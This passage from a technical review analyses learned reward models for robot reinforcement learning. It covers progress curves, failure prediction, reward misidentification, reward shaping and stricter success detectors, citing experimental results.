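The paper's appendix shows one success and one failure for each of four tasks. All four successes ended with a predicted reward between 0.63 and 0.65, and the failures went as follows:

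| Task | Highest score | Later score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reeds | 0.27 | -0.51 | The first cut lifted the reed without severing it |
| Making tea | 0.14 | -0.47 | The robot couldn't lift a lid off the table |
| Sorting objects held in one hand | 0.18 | -0.53 | The robot released them all into the same container |
| Putting a phone away | 0.60 | -0.26 | The robot couldn't close the lid of the box |

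Three of these attempts never came close to a successful attempt's final score. The fourth reached 0.60, when the robot had put the phone in the box and only the lid remained. A rule that accepted any attempt whose score passed 0.55 would have counted it as a success. A rule based on the final score would have rejected it, but that score isn't available until the attempt ends.

The score of 0.60 may not have been an error. The robot had done much of the task, and the model couldn't have predicted that it would fail to close the lid. But finishing the task adds too little to the score. If a phone in an open box scores 0.60 and a finished attempt scores 0.63 to 0.65, small prediction errors could hide the difference. Checking the lid separately would be safer than tuning the threshold.

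The score also declined late, falling to -0.26 only after the robot had failed several times to close the lid. In the reed-cutting attempt, by contrast, the score fell from 0.27 to -0.39 within two seconds of the bad cut.

The labels may contribute to both problems, because every segment of a failed video has a negative target, even those where the robot is doing well. While the robot is putting the phone in the box, a failed attempt can look just like a successful one. The two have opposite targets, so the model will tend to predict something in between.

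Bi and colleagues argue that a rise followed by a fall lets the model distinguish states from which the robot can recover from those in which it can't. None of the curves they describe shows a recovery, so these examples don't test that claim. They are also a small selection from four tasks. (The main text of the paper describes a different set of curves, for screwing in a light bulb.)

### Reference curves that fall and recover

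An outcome label shows that the phone attempt failed, but not when its score should have started to fall. Checking the timing requires a reference curve that falls when the robot loses progress and rises when it recovers.

*Grana* (2026) constructs such a curve for a robot with nine subtasks, including inserting a screw. The robot had completed six subtasks when it lost the screw. It then picked up a drill, carried it to the empty hole, put it back and reached for the screw again. The robot moved almost continuously for about 19 seconds, but the reference curve stays at 6/9 because none of this movement advanced the insertion. The curve rises only when the robot starts to recover the screw, and it reaches 7/9 at 37.2 seconds, when the screw is in.

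Carrying a drill to the hole when the screw is missing is a demanding test of whether a model scores progress on the task or just the arm's motion. A model that recognises typical sequences of actions might raise its score, because this would be a sensible next step if the screw were there. A model that counts frames would also raise its score. The correct curve stays flat because the arm is making no progress on the task, even though its movements look purposeful.

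The exact height of the plateau is partly a convention, as is the progress left after the cup falls. Here, a robot that loses the screw also loses its partial credit for the insertion but keeps all its credit for earlier subtasks. A benchmark can depend less on such choices by testing when and in which direction the score changes, and giving less weight to its exact value.

*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real robots, evaluates several of these abilities separately. It finds that models whose scores accurately track forward progress can still be poor at detecting setbacks, the weakness that VOC on successful videos would hide. Models that distinguish successes from failures well can also miss fine details of the instruction. Models also struggle to identify when a failure occurs and to assess recoveries, and these weaknesses persist when the robot or its surroundings change.

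Some of the difficulty is that a single image may fit two stages of a task. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* covers parcel handling and the scanning and storage of medicine bottles, where such ambiguity is likely. A bottle in the gripper may look the same before and after a scan. The paper's model therefore keeps a visual memory of the attempt. Like Robometer, it predicts a probability for each level of progress, but it chooses one of the peaks in the distribution instead of taking the average. It favors peaks close to the previous estimate but allows the estimate to fall if the distribution supports it.

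When the gripper hid the cup in the earlier example, averaging gave a misleading 0.35. Choosing a peak would keep the score at 0.6 until the cup was visible on the table, then let it fall to 0.1. This would avoid a false dip but delay detection of a real drop. Plotting the whole distribution would show the uncertainty that a single line leaves out.

### A separate prediction of failure

Some risks of failure also don't show up in a progress curve. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes a misaligned connector towards a socket. Progress seems to rise as the connector gets closer, but the risk of jamming it also rises. Pulling back to realign it lowers progress but improves the chance of success.

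Their model, FIERCE, therefore has two outputs. One predicts progress from what the cameras have recorded so far. The other predicts the probability of eventual failure,

$$f_t = P(\text{failure} \mid h_t, A_t, g, b_t; \pi)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of the attempt, $A_t$ the actions that the robot is about to take, $g$ the task, $b_t$ the time left, and $\pi$ the policy that will continue afterwards. This isn't one minus progress, because both can be low after a drop if the robot usually recovers.

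The training label for the second output is whether the attempt failed, repeated at every step where the model makes a prediction. The label doesn't show when the failure began, so the early frames of the dropped cup have the same label as the frames after the drop. The model can still learn to make different predictions for them. If 30% of attempts that look like frame 3 eventually fail, the best prediction there is 0.3. After the drop, the best prediction should be much higher, unless the policy often recovers.

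Tan and colleagues tested FIERCE's failure scores on held-out tasks from VLABench, a robot-manipulation benchmark. When they used each attempt's highest score, a randomly chosen failure scored above a randomly chosen success about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for Foresight, an earlier detector that also uses the robot's planned actions. The scores gave some warning, but not much, halfway through an attempt, when the figure was 69% for FIERCE and 65% for the best earlier method.

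The comparison doesn't include an alarm based on a progress curve, such as Robometer's, so it doesn't show that a separate output detects failures better than a progress curve does. The scores could also rank failures above successes without being accurate probabilities. Tan and colleagues describe FIERCE as a source of training feedback, not as an alarm for a working robot.

Comparing predicted progress with predicted failure can help a person choose which videos to inspect first. If both are high, either the robot has reached a risky state or one of the predictions is wrong, and a person can check which. Agreement between the two outputs is less informative because they share the network that processes the images. If that network misidentifies an object, they may both be wrong.

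The failure score may also improve what a robot learns. Tan and colleagues trained policies to put a peg in a hole and stack cups, with 300 practice attempts per task. The policies succeeded 91% and 93% of the time with a penalty for predicted failure, and 82% and 88% without the penalty but with the failure output still trained. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance. When Tan and colleagues retrained the model without information about the robot's planned actions, success fell further, to 78% and 84%, and the experiments don't show why.

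## What a robot learns from a misjudged failure

Researchers usually record a reward model's test videos before they train a policy on it, so the share of misjudged videos stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, the share of misjudged attempts can grow, because training reinforces failures that score well by mistake. An error that affects one test video in a thousand can eventually affect nearly every attempt the robot makes.

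### How training multiplies a rare error

Suppose training maximises the predicted score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy. If the policy can freely change how often it makes each kind of attempt $x$, the best trade-off is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\hat R(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the attempt's starting share and $\hat R(x)$ is its predicted score. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In this invented example, the reward model makes one kind of mistake, which is to score a rare failure slightly above a success.

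| Kind of attempt | Predicted score | Starting share | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.02$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 0 | 89.9% | 8.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success | 0.9 | 10% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 40.3% | 0.5% |
| Misjudged failure | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 59.7% | 99.5% |

With moderate optimisation, the success rate rises from 10% to 93% and the error looks harmless. With stronger optimisation against the same reward model, the success rate falls to 0.5%. If the misjudged failure scored the same as a success, there would still be only one such failure for every hundred successes. In practice, though, an equal score can cause trouble if the failure is easier to produce, as when a robot can grasp the nearest object instead of the right one.

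The formula only reweights the attempts that the starting policy already makes. A real policy also tries new movements, so training can lead it into states that the reward model's videos don't show.

### Accurate rewards and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem systematically. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to a poor policy when reinforcement learning optimises it.

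They used three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they added noise to an expert policy to get attempts of varying quality and trained a reward network on 52,326 preferences computed from the true reward. The network's inputs were numbers such as positions and joint speeds, not video. They then trained policies on the learned reward for a million steps, with three random seeds.

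| Task | Test accuracy on preferences | Success, trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The policies learned to score highly on the learned reward, so poor training doesn't explain their low success rates. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged a total of 45.0 under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4.

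In this case, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range in that data. The test didn't reveal the error because the reward network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm wasn't spinning.

In the feeding task, the network had learned to penalize the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value. Let $d$ be the distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The rewards $-|d|$ and $-d$ are identical when $d \ge 0$, and most training attempts approached from the front. But at $d = -0.2$, the first gives -0.2 and the second gives 0.2, which is higher than the reward of 0 for reaching the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

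Missing information caused a similar failure. In another feeding test, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network could observe everything the preferences depended on, but only 4% when it couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed that information. A camera that can't see what is on the spoon could cause the same problem for a video reward model.

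Higher validation accuracy doesn't reliably lead to better behaviour. One of Tien and colleagues' networks scored 99.5% but led to worse behaviour than another that scored 98.5%. The X-MAGICAL experiments showed a similar mismatch between ranking and policy success.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reliance on misleading correlations "reward confusion." It notes that such correlations can make an agent pursue the wrong goal or fail to learn anything. In its example, the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

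Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found the same pattern with a VLM that judges video. They trained policies on a simulated nut-assembly task using only the VLM's yes-or-no outputs. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policies never completed the task. In an example sequence, the VLM labeled the task successful well before it was done.

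### Three uses of a learned reward

How much harm such an error does depends on what the reward is used for.

| Use | What a false positive does | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The whole objective | Can make a failure the best available behaviour | Higher predicted rewards for real successes |
| A success detector | Ends an attempt early, or labels a failure as an example to copy | A second check of the verdict |
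| Shaping added to a true success reward | Gives early credit to a wrong action | The true reward, and later shaping terms that cancel the credit |

When a learned reward is the whole objective, as in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, no other training signal can show that the robot failed. Training on a fixed set of recordings reduces this risk because the policy can't collect new false positives, but misjudged recordings can still affect what it learns. Liang and colleagues trained policies this way on a small robot arm, using a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations. Across two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward did no better than a simple success reward, which Liang and colleagues attribute to its coarse grades and its high scores for poor attempts.

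Robometer worked best there with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a reward 50 steps away about 0.5% of its full weight. The policy therefore depends heavily on predicted progress during the attempt. This speeds up learning if the predictions are good, but the final outcome does little to correct them if they are wrong.

### Verdicts that end or label an attempt

A robot that practises on its own needs a signal for when to stop, which a success detector can provide. Liang and colleagues tested two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward, on a robot arm, using each both to score the robot's progress and to detect success. People intervened only to reset the scene. The pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. Training with Robometer raised this to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%.

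RoboReward often gave full reward for an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. Each such error reinforced the wrong action and ended the attempt before the robot could correct itself.

The gap was wider on a two-stage task, where a detected success moved the robot on to the next stage. The policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. If the reward model signals success before the first stage is complete, the robot starts the second stage from a scene that may make it impossible.

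Each result comes from 20 trials. On the simpler task, the counts were 17 successes against 11, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. On the two-stage task they were 14 against 4, a difference much less likely to arise by chance. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, and Gumbsch and colleagues note that studies on real robots often report only one run because of the cost.

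Training a policy with a detector can also leave it worse than no further training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, 2026) trained policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what a camera would record after a series of actions. Before this training, the policies succeeded 43.4% of the time on four groups of simulated tasks. For each group, they trained a success classifier on ten expert demonstrations, one per task. They used the ends of the demonstrations as positive examples, and earlier segments and segments of other tasks as negatives.

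Policies trained on this classifier's outputs fell to 31.7%. With an untuned Qwen3-VL in its place, they rose to 49.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier had overfitted to the look of expert demonstrations and misclassified the imperfect attempts in the generated videos. Its negative examples also included no failed attempts, which probably contributed to the errors.

### Shaping a true success reward

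In reward shaping, engineers keep a true reward for success and add intermediate rewards so that the policy learns faster. Nie and colleagues use the form

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the true reward, $p_t$ is the predicted progress and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They freeze the reward model during policy training and set $p$ to 0 once an attempt has ended.

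Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. The reason is that almost all of the added terms cancel in the discounted return. For an attempt with $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0$$

Since $p_T = 0$, only $-p_0$ remains. This depends on the starting scene, which the policy can't change, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same however inaccurate the predictions are, even if they are a fixed set of random numbers.

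But bad predictions can still slow learning. In the cup video, true progress falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the robot drops the cup, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the shaping term is $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0.6 = -0.501$. If a model only counts frames, its prediction rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the robot gets a small reward of $0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.7 = +0.092$ for dropping the cup.

With the frame counter, a shaping term of $0 - 1.0 = -1.0$ removes this credit only when the attempt ends after frame 10. A policy with accurate estimates of future rewards would account for this penalty. Early in training, the policy lacks these estimates, so it may first learn to repeat the drop and then need many more attempts to unlearn it. On a real robot, training may stop before the policy unlearns the drop.

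The cancellation also requires engineers to set the final $p$ to 0. Otherwise, a failed attempt whose last frame scored 0.95 would keep most of that as a bonus. In one robot experiment, Liang and colleagues added predicted progress itself to the reward instead of its change, which the proof doesn't cover. A robot could then collect reward by waiting, like the arm that holds the cup at 0.6.

### When shaping helps and when it hurts

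Nie and colleagues compared three shaping rewards with the true success reward alone on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, in four groups. Each policy adjusted the actions of the same pretrained policy. The table gives the average success rate near the end of a fixed amount of training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% (6.8) | 47.4% (3.1) | 66.4% (3.4) | 26.8% (8.8) |
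| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% (4.8) | 57.6% (6.1) | 64.0% (3.9) | 31.7% (4.9) |
| With Robometer | 34.0% (5.0) | 60.6% (6.5) | 56.4% (5.7) | 40.9% (19.0) |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% (6.9) | 72.2% (3.0) | 76.3% (3.6) | 54.6% (8.7) |

Policies trained with Robometer did worse than those trained with the success reward alone on two of the four groups, Spatial and Goal. The gap on Spatial is within the spread between runs. The gap on Goal is about 10 points, more than three standard errors if the runs are independent, so Robometer's shaping probably slowed learning there. Robometer helped on the other two groups, but its results on LIBERO-10 were very uneven. Averaged over all four groups, Robometer's advantage over the success reward was less than 4 points, while Event2Reward's was 18.

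The comparison between Event2Reward and Robometer was fairly even, because Nie and colleagues adapted both to each group with the same 200 attempts. But Event2Reward was their own method, and it used a newer base model than Robometer. They gave Robo-Dopamine one demonstration per task, as its procedure prescribes.

It's also unclear how much of its advantage came from the large collection of annotated robot failures. Without the training stage that used this collection, success on the Object tasks fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%, still well above Robometer's. Both versions learned from annotated attempts during adaptation, so a few failures from the task itself may account for much of the advantage.

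Robometer's shaping helped more consistently on real robots. The researchers trained policies for 30 minutes on six tasks, with three runs for each task and reward.

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward's advantage was largest on insertion, where a plug may be very close to its socket without going in. In a separate comparison, a policy with Event2Reward's shaping reached ten successful plug insertions in a row in 15 minutes, while a policy with the success reward alone took about 45 minutes. Each policy had only one run, so the threefold difference is only a rough indication.

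### Stricter tests for success

Where no true success reward is available, researchers can try to make the detector harder to satisfy. Gumbsch and colleagues do this by rewriting the instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with three to ten successful demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task was complete. It cuts each demonstration off at every frame, so the shorter clips become examples of unfinished attempts. A second VLM looks at the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, and the method keeps the instruction if it raises

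$$O = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The weight of 0.01 makes a one-percentage-point drop in the false positive rate count as much as accepting every success instead of none. These are the results for a simulated task in which a robot moves a can.

| Instruction | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted | $O$ |
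|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
| Tuned | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Any that always produces "no" | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

The objective is so lopsided that a detector that rejects everything, though useless for training, scores almost as well as the tuned one (last row, calculated from the formula). Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction to reject everything, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

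The tuned instructions tend to spell out visible conditions, for example that a mug must be fully under the coffee machine. Some misdescribe the scene but suit the VLM's perception, such as one that calls a blue stick red. Policies trained with tuned instructions did better on all four tasks in one simulated benchmark. On a real robot tasked with putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained on true rewards. After about 100 attempts, their success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

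The false-positive rate of zero comes from the same demonstrations the method used for tuning, so the rate on new attempts may be higher. Because the unfinished clips are cut from successful attempts, they contain no dropped cans or wrong objects.

A simpler change is to require the VLM to be more confident before counting an attempt as a success. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to pick out successes among attempts generated by a world model, then trained a policy to imitate them. When they checked 40 attempts by hand, they found that the VLM's direct yes-or-no answers misclassified 8 of the 18 failures and 7 of the 22 successes. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives.

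The direct answers would have been a poor filter for a difficult task such as drawing a complete circle, which the starting policy managed in only 22% of attempts. At the same error rates, just 30% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. A stricter threshold rejects more of the real successes as well as more of the failures, but a world model can easily generate more attempts.

The generated video can also be wrong. When Guo and colleagues trained their world model only on expert demonstrations, it generated videos of success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. No threshold on the reward model would correct this, because the videos do show successes. Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts to the training data cut the number to 1 in 20. With both changes, two rounds of training raised average success on five kinds of task from 46% to 87%, while imitating only the successful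 real attempts raised it to 75%.

Wang and colleagues check for this kind of error by generating a second video. If the VLM classifies an attempt as a success, their method replays the same actions in the world model with different random noise, and discards the attempt if the second video appears to show a failure. This check raised the average success rate from 49.4% to 52.3%. It should work best against random errors in video generation. If the robot smoothly opens the wrong drawer and the VLM counts that as a success, the second video will probably pass too.

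### Lower scores for unfamiliar states

These checks don't update the reward model as the policy discovers new states. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to update it with *PROGRESSOR*, a method that learns progress from videos of experts. During reinforcement learning, they keep training the reward model on frames from the robot's own attempts, with targets below its current predictions. They also keep training it on the expert videos, which helps keep scores up for familiar states. The expert videos would not show a state like the spinning arm, so its high score should fall as the robot visits that state more often.

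The method's drawback is that it also reduces the reward for unfamiliar successes. As the policy improves, more of its frames deserve a high score, so the method depends more on those frames resembling the expert's.

Performance got worse when Tien and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of penalising the policy for leaving familiar states. They had to use another learned model to estimate how unfamiliar a state was, and the policy could exploit that model's errors too.

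### False positives and false negatives

False positives are arguably worse than missed successes because training makes them more frequent. After a missed success, the policy can still learn from other successes that the detector accepts.

The number of errors of each kind also depends on how good the policy already is. The following figures apply the error rates from the can task to whole attempts.

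| Policy's success rate | Failures rewarded per 100 attempts, original instruction | Successes missed per 100 attempts, tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 2 |
| 20% | 21 | 6 |
| 50% | 13 | 16 |
| 90% | 3 | 28 |

At a success rate of 5%, the original instruction rewards five failures for every real success, so the tuned instruction's strictness is clearly worthwhile. At 90%, the tuned instruction discards 28 useful successes to avoid 3 false ones. A fixed weight of 100 to 1 is hard to justify at that rate, unless the policy can easily exploit the few remaining false positives.

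False negatives are also more serious when they are systematic. If a detector misses 31% of successes at random, the robot needs about 45% more attempts to collect the same number of rewarded successes. If the detector always rejects attempts in which the robot approaches from the left, the policy may learn to avoid a method that works. If the starting policy succeeds only by approaching from the left, it gets no reward.

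When a reward model is used for shaping, neither kind of error changes the best policy, but both can slow learning. Predicting a drop in progress that didn't occur discourages a useful action, and missing a setback encourages a harmful one. A model tuned to be strict about success may therefore be a poor choice for shaping if it does this by giving low scores throughout the attempt.
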